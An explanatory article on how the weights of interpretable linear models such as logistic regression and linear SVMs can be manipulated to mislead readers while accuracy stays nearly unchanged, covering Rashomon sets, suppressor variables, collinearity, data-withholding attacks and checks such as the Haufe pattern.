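# Adversarial manipulation of feature weights in interpretable linear models

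## Linear classifiers, their weights, and what an attacker can change

Adversarial manipulation of feature weights means deliberately changing the weights, the numbers inside a linear model, so that people who read them draw a wrong conclusion about what drives the predictions, while the predictions stay about as good as before. Linear models are old and simple, and part of their appeal is that anyone can inspect them. A hospital may use one to estimate from a few measurements whether a patient will develop diabetes, and a bank may use one to decide on a loan. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of attacks on neural networks, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) assume that a simple linear model needs no special explanation technique because an analyst can examine the learned weights. An analyst can do so, but many quite different sets of weights can predict almost equally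 well, and a person who controls the model or its data can choose among them.

### The score, the losses and the odds ratio

A linear classifier takes a list of features, meaning inputs such as age or blood glucose, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds a constant b:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The result s is the score. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both compute it, but they use it differently and learn w differently.

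Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). To train the model, an analyst codes the outcome y as +1 for patients who had the event and −1 for those who did not, then finds the weights that minimize the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), averaged over the records. A record's loss is small when its score has the same sign as y and is large in magnitude. The loss never reaches zero, so even correctly classified patients influence the weights.

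A linear SVM predicts a class from the sign of the score and gives no probability. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), is zero when a record is far enough on the correct side of the boundary (ys ≥ 1). Training minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², which is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ. This regularisation keeps the weights small, which widens the margin between the two classes. Many logistic regressions use a similar penalty. The analyst chooses λ, and different choices give different weights.

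For logistic regression a weight has an exact meaning. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and rearranging the sigmoid gives log(p/(1 − p)) = s. One more unit of feature j, with the other features held still, therefore adds w_j to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by e^(w_j), the odds ratio. Take an invented model of five-year diabetes risk, with age in decades and fasting glucose in mmol/L:

s = −8 + 0.3 × age + 0.9 × glucose

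A 60-year-old with a glucose of 6.0 has a score of −0.8 and a risk of 31%. At a glucose of 7.0, the score is 0.1 and the risk is 52%. The odds rise from 0.45 to 1.11, a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5. For a 40-year-old whose glucose goes from 5.0 to 6.0, the risk rises from 9% to 20%, which is a smaller increase in probability but the same factor of 2.5 on the odds. An SVM's score is not a log-odds, so its weights cannot be converted to factors on the odds. They show only how far, and in which direction, a feature moves the score.

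A weight explanation gives the signs, sizes or ranking of a model's weights as the reason for its predictions, and it is the attacker's target.

### Equal predictions, equal loss, equal accuracy

An attacker who changes the weights must keep something else fixed, or the change will attract attention. The attacker could preserve the model's predictions, its loss or its accuracy, which are easy to confuse.

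*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a dissertation mostly about neural networks, distinguishes agreement between models from equal accuracy. Two models agree if they give the same prediction for nearly every input. Equally accurate models can still err on different people. If one model misclassifies ten patients out of a hundred and another misclassifies ten others, both are 90% accurate, but they disagree about twenty patients.

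Log-loss can change even when accuracy does not. Doubling both weights and the constant in the diabetes model doubles every score but keeps its sign, so with a cut-off at 50% no patient changes class and accuracy stays the same. But the odds ratio for glucose rises from 2.5 to 6.0, and the 60-year-old's risk drops from 31% to 17%. If the original weights had the lowest possible log-loss, the doubled weights must have a higher one. Someone who checks only accuracy would miss the large change in the apparent link between glucose and diabetes.

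Measurements on real data show the same gap. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), the attacker tries to damage the model rather than its explanation, by raising the log-loss on clean training records. On a stock-market dataset, mean test accuracy fell by only 0.003 to 0.012 from 0.512, which was already barely better than chance. The paper warns that a plateau in test accuracy need not mean a plateau in the attacker's success, because probabilities can change without changing any predicted class, and training loss and test loss need not move together.

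The attacker therefore has to preserve different things depending on who checks the model. A hospital that kept last year's risk estimates can compare them with the model's current ones patient by patient, which is much harder to pass than a check of a single accuracy figure.

### The attack as an optimisation

Most of the attacks on linear models fit one formula. Let w be the honest weights, t the target explanation that the attacker would like readers to see, D some measure of distance, and L the loss. The attacker looks for new weights w′ that

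minimise D(w′, t) subject to L(w′) ≤ L(w) + ε

with the constant b free to change as well. The number ε is the loss tolerance, the increase in loss that the attacker can cause without arousing suspicion. The weights that satisfy the constraint form what researchers call a Rashomon set, and its extent decides how close to t the attacker can get. D need not compare every weight. An attacker may care only that the weight on gender looks negligible, or that the weight on a drug has a minus sign.

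For a single weight, the formula is closely related to work in statistics. In *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, Coker, Rudin and King (2018) look for the smallest and largest values that a quantity such as one coefficient can take while the loss stays below a fixed limit. They had in mind honest researchers who make different but reasonable choices, but the resulting interval is also the range within which an attacker can place the coefficient. They show that when the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary logistic regression without a penalty, the interval coincides with a profile-likelihood confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty about an estimate. At the usual 95% level, the interval allows the total log-loss to rise by about 1.92, which is less than 0.002 per patient over 1,000 patients. An ε of that size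 lets an attacker put the weight anywhere in its 95% interval, provided the other weights adjust to compensate.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) writes the trade-off as a penalty instead of a hard limit. Working with neural networks, it minimises the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs plus a constant times the squared difference between the new explanation and the target. For a linear score the explanation is w′, so the second term pulls the weights directly towards t, while the first keeps the predictions, and not just the loss, close to the old model's.

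The general idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) defined adversarial model manipulation as fine-tuning that drastically changes a model's explanations without reducing its accuracy much. Accuracy on the ImageNet image dataset fell by around two percentage points. An online overview by DFKI, a German AI research institute, divides such attacks into targeted ones, which steer the model towards a chosen explanation, and untargeted ones, which only move the explanation far from the original. The formula above is the targeted version. In the untargeted version, the attacker maximises the distance from w under the same constraint.

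### Points of access

Three things are open to change, and different people control them.

An attacker can most directly change the weights themselves after training. The vendor that ships the model, the company that hosts it, and the analyst who types its coefficients into a report all have access to them. Outsiders can gain access too. Noppel and colleagues mention outsourced training, hosted machine-learning platforms, and intruders who replace a deployed model. Access can also be physical. *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments that flip individual bits in the stored weight vector of a linear SVM and track the accuracy after each change. The experiments did not flip the sign bit, the one bit that would turn a risk factor into a protective one.

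Whoever builds the model chooses its inputs, how to encode them, and how strong a penalty to apply. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank whose logistic regression for loans relies heavily on gender. The bank adds the tax each applicant paid as another input and uses it to rearrange the weights without changing any decision. The attacker in this case is the model's owner, who wants to mislead customers and regulators.

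The third way to attack is through the training data. This route is open to the widest range of people besides the owner, including clinics that contribute records, data brokers, registry staff and sometimes the patients. Adding or altering records is data poisoning, but an attacker can also withhold data. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, attacked linear and logistic regression by hiding selected entries. They chose target weights much as in the optimisation above, fixing one feature's weight at zero and fitting the rest as well as the data allow, so that accuracy suffers little. In a two-feature illustration with logistic regression, hiding one feature in 8.4% of the records brought its weight close to zero once the analyst had filled the gaps with the average. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 83.1%. The attack would work even if contributors cryptographically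 signed every value, because it doesn't forge any data. It assumes that the attacker sees the full dataset and knows how the analyst handles missing values.

### Why changing one patient's record is a different attack

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes the best-known attack on explanations, which alters the input image and leaves the neural network unchanged. In one example, changes too slight to see moved the region marked as important from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the image a trailer truck.

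This cannot work on w. A common explanation of a neural network is the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input, and the gradient varies from one input to the next. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a linear score, H is zero, so the gradient is w for every patient, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) traces the weakness of neural networks to the strong curvature of the surfaces on which their output is constant. For a linear model those surfaces are flat, and w is perpendicular to them everywhere.

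The sigmoid in logistic regression complicates this only slightly. When importance is measured on the probability, all the importances grow or shrink together, so their signs, ranking and ratios don't change. Ghorbani and colleagues list a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function as the simplest model open to their attack, but their own formula gives the same relative change in importance for every feature.

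An attacker who alters one patient's inputs can change the explanation given to that patient. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes, for linear regression, the weight w_j as a global attribution from the product w_j·x_j as a local one, and the same products make up a classifier's score. Analysts often measure these contributions relative to the average patient, as w_j(x_j − μ_j), where μ_j is the feature's mean. If the average patient in the diabetes example is 50 and has a glucose of 5.5, then for the 60-year-old with a glucose of 6.0, age contributes 0.30 to the score and glucose 0.45. If someone records this patient as 66 with a glucose of 5.8, the score is still −0.8 and the risk still 31%, but age now contributes 0.48 and glucose 0.27, so age replaces glucose as the leading reason. The model's weights are still 0.3 and 0.9, and no other patient's explanation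 has changed.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the two attacks in the same notation. Input perturbation replaces x with x′ and keeps the model fixed, while model manipulation replaces the model and alters the explanations across the whole dataset. Both require the predictions to stay similar. The paper's entry for poisoning during training does not require this, so a poisoning attack in that literature can count as successful even if it noticeably changes the predictions.

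### How weights can mislead

The published table may list different weights from the ones the deployed software uses. Noppel describes a more elaborate version for black-box models, in which the operator trains several unbiased stand-in models alongside a biased one. For each case, the operator reports the explanation from the stand-in whose prediction is closest to the biased model's.

Even the weights a model actually uses can give a wrong idea of which features it depends on. In the bank example, tax is always 40% of income, so the bank can put a huge positive weight on income and a huge negative weight on tax, and the two cancel for every applicant. Gender still decides the outcome, but its weight now looks trivial beside the other two. A model can also depend on a feature that has zero weight, in the sense that its other inputs carry similar information. *True to the Model or True to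 the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model of five-year mortality trained on survey data from 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The paper explains the model's predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among features. A version that follows the weights gave body mass index no credit, while a version that respects the correlations between features gave it some, because waist circumference and the other inputs carry much of the same information. Chen and colleagues note that a model can depend in this way on a sensitive feature that its makers deliberately left out.

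*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, meaning that one is largely predictable from the others, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete in the sense of ordering every pair. The argument applies to models whose training involves some randomness, such as a random subsample of the records, so that any feature in a correlated group may rank first in that group.

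Finally, weights may describe the model correctly but mislead readers about causes in the world. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on a known set of 40 of the 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. The lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the ones it keeps may not be causal. Ranking genes by the method that follows the weights beat a random ordering, but it recovered fewer of the true genes than the method that shares credit among correlated ones. On a logistic regression of loan defaults, however, the ranking that follows the weights was more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change a lender's decision, because it pointed to the changes that lowered the predicted risk fastest. An attacker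 benefits when readers take an explanation of a prediction as an insight into causes, and Ghorbani and colleagues observe that users in medicine and economics often do.

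## How clinicians and analysts read weights

People read the weights of a linear classifier either to see how the model makes its predictions or to learn which features are associated with a disease, a brain state or malware. The weights describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but they are a much less reliable guide to those associations, and readers can draw wrong conclusions from them even when nobody has tampered with the model or its data.

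### Odds ratios, point scores and rankings

Clinical researchers usually publish a logistic regression as a table of odds ratios, one row per feature. Clinicians read a ratio above 1 as a risk factor and a ratio below 1 as protection. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (Kelly, Jensen et al., 2025) gives the usual justification that logistic regression is a "white-box" model because each weight corresponds directly to one feature's part in the output. The paper's model uses 91 inputs, such as questionnaire answers and demographic details, to predict whether psychologists will choose treatment for depression, panic, social phobia or specific phobia. It turns answers into questionnaire scores and scores into a treatment prediction, so a clinician can inspect it at either level.

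Doctors often prefer a point score at the bedside. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a point score as a linear model with few features and whole-number weights, and says that physicians have developed hundreds of them. A machine-learning algorithm produced one of the paper's examples, which predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and three items about earlier arrests add a point each. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, 2 means 73.1%, and 3 means 88.1%. These are the values of the sigmoid at 0, 1 and 2, so the model is a logistic regression with a constant of −1, and each point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, or about 2.7. Analysts can also make a point score by rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression,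 but Rudin warns that this tends to make it inaccurate.

Researchers mostly use the weights of linear SVMs to rank features. In genomics, the standard reference is *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (2002), by Guyon, Weston and colleagues. Their procedure, recursive feature elimination, trains a linear SVM on the activity of thousands of genes, discards the gene with the smallest squared weight, and repeats with the remaining genes. The genes discarded last rank highest, and biologists then look among them for genes involved in the cancer.

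Neuroscientists train similar classifiers to distinguish two experimental conditions using recordings from many places in the brain, then draw the weights as a map. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call it a widespread misconception that large weights mark the regions most strongly related to the condition. They imagine a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

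The Android malware detector Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues published in 2014, shows SVM weights to analysts. Each feature is 1 or 0 depending on whether an app has a given property, such as requesting a permission, calling a system function or containing a network address. A feature therefore adds either its full weight to the score or nothing. For each flagged app, Drebin lists the features with the largest contributions in plain sentences. An analyst can inspect the app to confirm that it has a listed feature, such as sending text messages, but can't check the weight this way because it depends on all the other apps in the training data.

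### The asthma case

The best-known argument for reading a model before using it comes from pneumonia care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model in which having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. In Lipton's retelling in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the association in the data was real because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment, and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model for triage would have treated these patients less aggressively, and the prediction would no longer have been accurate.

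The model was a generalised additive model, which replaces each product of weight and feature with a curve. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the curve reduces to a single number that people can read like a weight in logistic regression.

Accuracy figures would not have exposed the problem, because test patients from the same hospitals had received the same care. Finding it took someone who could see the asthma weight and knew enough medicine to object to it. Manipulated weights are dangerous because they can mislead this reviewer. If the records had also listed inhaler prescriptions, a developer who wanted the model approved could have moved most of the negative weight from asthma to the prescriptions, and a doctor checking the asthma weight would have found nothing odd.

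### The debate over simple models

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of fitting separate explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin objects that the weight on race belonged to ProPublica's model. COMPAS appears to be non-linear, and it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

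Rudin also disputes that simple models are less accurate. When the data are structured and the features meaningful, logistic regression often performs about as well as neural networks or boosted trees. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms that long contain an error. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

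Some object to publishing a model because people will game it. Lipton's example is FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them better able to repay. Rudin replies that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed, since raising one's score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. This dispute covers applicants who change their inputs but not the publisher who chooses the weights.

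Lipton's more basic reply is that linear models are not interpretable in every sense. Their training is easy to understand and converges to a unique solution. But nobody can hold thousands of weights in mind at once, and a weight on a heavily engineered feature may mean nothing to a reader. Linear models often need such features to compete with neural networks. Even the weight on a plain feature depends on preprocessing, since a change of units is enough to rescale it. It also depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

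Invented numbers show how the sign flips. Suppose that 2,000 people are split evenly between frail and healthy, and that the frail are far more likely to get vaccinated:

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 96 of 800 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Healthy | 6 of 200 (3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 102 of 1,000 (10.2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |

A logistic regression of flu on vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.27, an odds ratio of 1.31. Adding frailty as a second feature changes the weight to about −0.59, an odds ratio of 0.55. Each weight is correct for the comparison its model makes. Both models have an accuracy of 90.9% at a 50% cut-off, because neither predicts flu for anyone. A publisher who wanted the vaccine to look harmful could therefore leave out frailty without lowering this accuracy.

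### Collinearity and causal readings

Signs can mislead even when the list of features is complete. When features are collinear, ordinary training can give them large weights of opposite sign, like those the bank deliberately chose for income and tax. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows this for linear regression on two physics datasets, on superconductors and the dynamics of glassy materials. The models predicted well, but their weights, averaged over 500 resamples of the data, swung between positive and negative from one feature to the next, even where neighbouring features were physically similar. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, removed much of the swing, but the paper advises caution in interpreting ridge weights too. The questionnaire model of Kelly and colleagues could have the same problem, since patients who report low mood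 also tend to report worry and poor sleep.

Causal interpretation is a separate problem. A weight describes how the model's prediction differs between people who differ in one feature and match on every other feature in the model. Reading it as the effect of changing that feature assumes that these people differ in nothing outside the model, but in the pneumonia data they also differed in treatment. Lipton notes that an unobserved cause can influence both a feature and the outcome, and regards the associations in a model as hypotheses that scientists could test by experiment.

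Adding more features does not always bring a weight closer to a causal effect. Excess weight raises the risk of diabetes partly by raising blood glucose. If the diabetes model from the previous section also included body mass index, the weight on it would leave out that part of the effect, because it compares people with equal glucose. Someone reading the table of odds ratios may conclude that losing weight hardly matters, since the table does not show which rows reflect a feature's whole effect and which reflect only part of it.

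### Suppressor variables

A model may require a large weight on a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such a feature a suppressor variable if it is statistically related to another feature that does have an association with the outcome. In the simplest example, from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor records the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. Another records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although it records none of the signal.

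The suppressor can have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have different averages on x₁ and identical averages on x₂. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. Linear discriminant analysis, which is optimal for the bell-shaped data in this example, gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. Logistic regression on a large sample of the same data would give the same ratio of weights.

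*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) suggests a medical version, in which a blood marker has a different baseline in men and women while the disease is equally common in both. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that half the patients are men, and that half of each sex have the disease. The marker averages 40 in healthy women and 50 in healthy men, the disease adds 5, and individual values scatter around these averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of disease exactly:

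s = −8.5 + 0.2 × marker − 2 × male

A logistic regression with enough data would find these weights. Men and women get the disease equally often, but the odds ratio for being male is e^(−2), or 0.14, which looks like strong protection. The ratio is correct only for men and women with the *same marker level*. A level of 50 is normal for a healthy man but high for a woman. The model uses sex only to correct for this difference in baseline, so at that level it gives a man a risk of 38% and a woman 82%.

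How often suppressors get large weights in real data depends on how noisy the signal is and how many features carry it. Haufe and colleagues propose a remedy for linear models that does not require retraining. They call a classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the condition behind them. A forward model goes the other way and describes how strongly the condition appears in each measurement. The Haufe transformation turns the weights w of a backward model into the *pattern* a of the corresponding forward model:

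a = Cov(x)·w / Var(s)

Here Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features and Var(s) is the variance of the score. Each entry of a is the covariance of one feature with the score, divided by Var(s), so it gives the average change in the feature that goes with a one-unit rise in the score. For a model with several outputs, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) multiplies by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix instead of dividing by Var(s).

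In the blood-marker example, the marker has a variance of 56.25, sex (coded 0 or 1) has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 2.5. Multiplying by the weights gives

marker: 56.25 × 0.2 + 2.5 × (−2) = 6.25

male: 2.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0

The variance of the score is 1.25, so the pattern is 5 for the marker and 0 for sex. The suppressor has disappeared.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reaches the same result by algebra for a two-feature classifier. It also shows that permutation importance, a popular alternative, still assigns importance to the suppressor when the two features are positively correlated. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling sex in the example would make the predictions worse because the model relies on it. The pattern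 removes suppressors completely in linear discriminant analysis without a penalty, but regularisation can make the cancellation incomplete. If a penalty shrank the weight on male from −2 to −1.5 and left the other weight alone, the covariance with sex would be 0.125 instead of zero. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* extends patterns to generalised additive models, which have the same problem with suppressors.

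*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two models with identical scores therefore have identical patterns, even if one of them ignores half the features. The paper illustrates this with two linear models trained to predict age from brain scans, with the weights forced to zero in large and very different areas of the image. A pattern can thus highlight an area that the model never uses. The paper treats this as a defect, but the same property makes the pattern a possible check on manipulated weights, since an attacker who preserves the scores cannot change the pattern.

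Researchers sometimes read patterns as if they were weights. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, trained a kernel ridge regression, a relative of linear regression, to tell self-identified African American and white American participants apart from the connections between 400 brain regions. Accuracy reached 85.3% in young adults. After applying the Haufe transformation, they reported which connections "contributed most to the prediction", among them links between the brain's default and attention networks. The transformed values show which connections vary with the model's output, but the model may put little weight on some of them. The regional values correlated at 0.73 with those from a second dataset of children and young people, which is good evidence that the association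 is stable but little evidence of which connections the model relies on.

### How well people read logistic weights

Even a weight with a clear meaning can be hard to use. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase. Of the 101 people invited, 46 responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training questions and answered enough of the rest. Each of six scenarios showed the weights of two models with two features, an input with each model's output, and a new value for one feature. One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a linearised copy that replaces the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. In the copy, a one-unit rise in a feature changes the probability by about w_j/5.2, whatever the starting point.

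For each model, participants said whether the output would rise or fall. They then chose the size of the change from about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or answered that they did not know. Size is harder to judge than direction because the same change in a feature can move the logistic model's output by different amounts. In one survey scenario, raising a feature by 3.455 takes that model's output from 0.09 to 0.21. In another, the same rise in the same feature takes it from 0.69 to 0.86. The linearised copy's output rises by 0.20 both times.

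Participants judged direction only slightly better with the linearised copy, as one would expect when the sign of the weight gives the answer. Their success rate was 3 to 16 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). The improvement was larger for size, at 23 to 50 points (95% confidence interval). When participants judged size with the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common response, followed by wrong answers, and few answers were correct. Most answers were correct with the linearised copy. When asked which model was easier to use, 13 people chose the linearised copy and one chose the logistic regression, but the most common answer was "neither".

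The result is only limited evidence against logistic regression, because the researchers did not tell participants what kind of model they were seeing, and the survey encouraged them to rely on intuition, although it allowed calculators. People can guess a straight-line rule from a few examples much more easily than a sigmoid, and a statistician who knew the formula could have computed every answer. Still, a patient or a judge who looks at a published table of weights is unlikely to do that arithmetic. The linearised model is not an easy replacement in medicine either, because it turns every risk below about 7% into zero, and doctors often have to act on risks that small.

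Doctors scored higher in a different test, reported in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. Hegselmann and colleagues showed them the risk curves of additive models and asked them to judge two-choice statements about the curves. Of their 360 answers, 83% were correct, compared with about half expected from guessing, and the doctors typically felt certain of their understanding. The two studies differ in readers, models and questions, so the scores are not comparable. Participants in the JPMorgan study were far better at reading a weight's direction than its size, which suggests that an attacker who flips a sign changes the part of a weight explanation that people take in.

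Health researchers still present weights to the public as explanations. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) predicted people's well-being from their habits and circumstances with a regularised linear regression, and used its coefficients directly as feature weights, without approximation. They then tested several ways of explaining the result to 1,252 participants. Every format raised satisfaction compared with no explanation, by 0.92 on the study's scale for visual explanations and by 0.22 for a comparison with the rest of the population. Satisfaction is a weak test of an explanation, since a coefficient with the wrong sign might please users just as much. The researchers decided against counterfactual explanations, which tell users what would happen if they changed a habit, because without a causal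 model users might take them as advice. Yet they recommend explanations that emphasise the habits users can change, and users could also read a large positive coefficient next to "sleep" as advice to sleep more.

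## Why very different weights can give nearly the same accuracy

The amount a feature's weight can change without much loss of accuracy depends mainly on how well the other features can replace that feature, and a short calculation gives this amount.

### The Rashomon set and its shape

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many good models for one dataset the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a chosen kind whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. The reference could be a model already in use, such as a hospital's risk score, even if it isn't the best possible model.

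Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, use a percentage instead and include every model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. With a 5% tolerance, log-loss can rise by 0.03 if the lowest is 0.6, but by only 0.005 if the lowest is 0.1. The percentage rule therefore allows a larger increase in loss where outcomes are hard to predict, as they often are in medicine.

For a linear model, the set has a simple approximate shape. Let w be the weights with the lowest loss, with the constant b included as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. Let Δ be a change to them. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

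L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the loss at w, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. At the minimum g is zero, so the models within ε of the best are those with

½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ε

The weights whose loss is close to that of w form an ellipsoid centred on w. It is short in directions where the loss curves steeply and long where the loss is nearly flat. An attacker looks for the long directions, because the weights can change a lot along them with little effect on the loss.

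*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that the ellipsoid is exact for linear regression with squared loss, with or without a ridge penalty. For logistic regression, it is an approximation. The Hessian of the log-loss is the average over patients of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the predicted risk. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) uses the same expression for a whole population. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a patient with a 50% risk and about 0.05 for one with a 5% risk, so patients with a predicted risk near 0% or 100% constrain the weights only weakly.

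The true set for logistic regression is convex but not quite an ellipsoid, and the error from approximating it with one grows with ε. To address this, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) gives a method that starts from the Hessian's ellipsoid and searches for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. The method is for additive models, but once the steps in their curves are fixed, fitting them is the same as fitting a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights.

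### The cheapest way to move one weight

Suppose an attacker wants to change weight j by δ. Leaving all the other weights alone raises the loss by ½H_jj·δ². Letting the others adjust is usually much cheaper. The attacker then has to

minimise ½ΔᵀHΔ subject to Δ_j = δ

With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the solution satisfies HΔ = μe_j, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. So Δ = μH⁻¹e_j, and since entry j must equal δ, μ = δ/(H⁻¹)_jj. The rise in loss is

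½ΔᵀHΔ = ½μδ = δ²/(2(H⁻¹)_jj)

Each other weight k moves by δ(H⁻¹)_kj/(H⁻¹)_jj. Setting the rise equal to the loss tolerance gives the largest shift that the attacker can hide:

δ_max = √(2ε(H⁻¹)_jj)

The same result follows from *ElliCE* (2026), which looks for advice to rejected applicants that stays valid whichever near-optimal model a lender uses. In that paper, the lowest score any model in the ellipsoid gives an input x is w·x − √(2ε·xᵀH⁻¹x). Replacing x with e_j turns the score into weight j and the square root into δ_max.

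Adjusting the other weights can let an attacker move one weight further. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) calculates how far the last layer of an image classifier, itself a logistic regression, can move in a fixed direction d before reaching the edge of the ellipsoid. That distance is √(2ε/(dᵀHd)). For a single weight with the rest frozen, it is √(2ε/H_jj), which is never larger than δ_max and is much smaller when the features are collinear.

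For squared loss and standardised features (mean 0, variance 1), (H⁻¹)_jj equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of feature j's variance that a linear combination of the other features can predict. Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor and use it to identify imprecise estimates. An attacker can also use it to find the weights that are easiest to move. If the other features predict 90% of a feature's variance, its weight can move √10, or about 3.2, times as far as it could if they predicted none.

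### Two correlated features

Take a linear regression with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, and a loss of ½E(y − w·x)². The Hessian has ones on its diagonal and ρ elsewhere, so (H⁻¹)_jj = 1/(1 − ρ²). Moving one weight by δ costs δ²(1 − ρ²)/2, and the other weight moves by −ρδ to compensate. For a move of 0.5:

| Correlation ρ | Rise in loss | Change in the other weight | Largest hidden shift if ε = 0.01 |
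|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.045 | −0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.012 | −0.475 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | −0.495 | 1.00 |

If the other weight were held fixed, the rise would be 0.125 in every row. As the correlation increases, the room to change the weights grows slowly at first and then very fast, so a correlation of 0.5 helps an attacker little.

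Suppose both honest weights are 0.4 and the outcome has variance 1. At ρ = 0.95, the model explains 62.4% of that variance. The attacker lowers the first weight to −0.1 and raises the second to 0.875. The first feature now appears to lower the outcome slightly, and the model appears to rely almost entirely on the second. Yet it still explains 60.0% of the variance, and its scores have a 0.98 correlation with the original scores. With uncorrelated features, the same change to the first weight would cut the explained variance from 32% to 7%.

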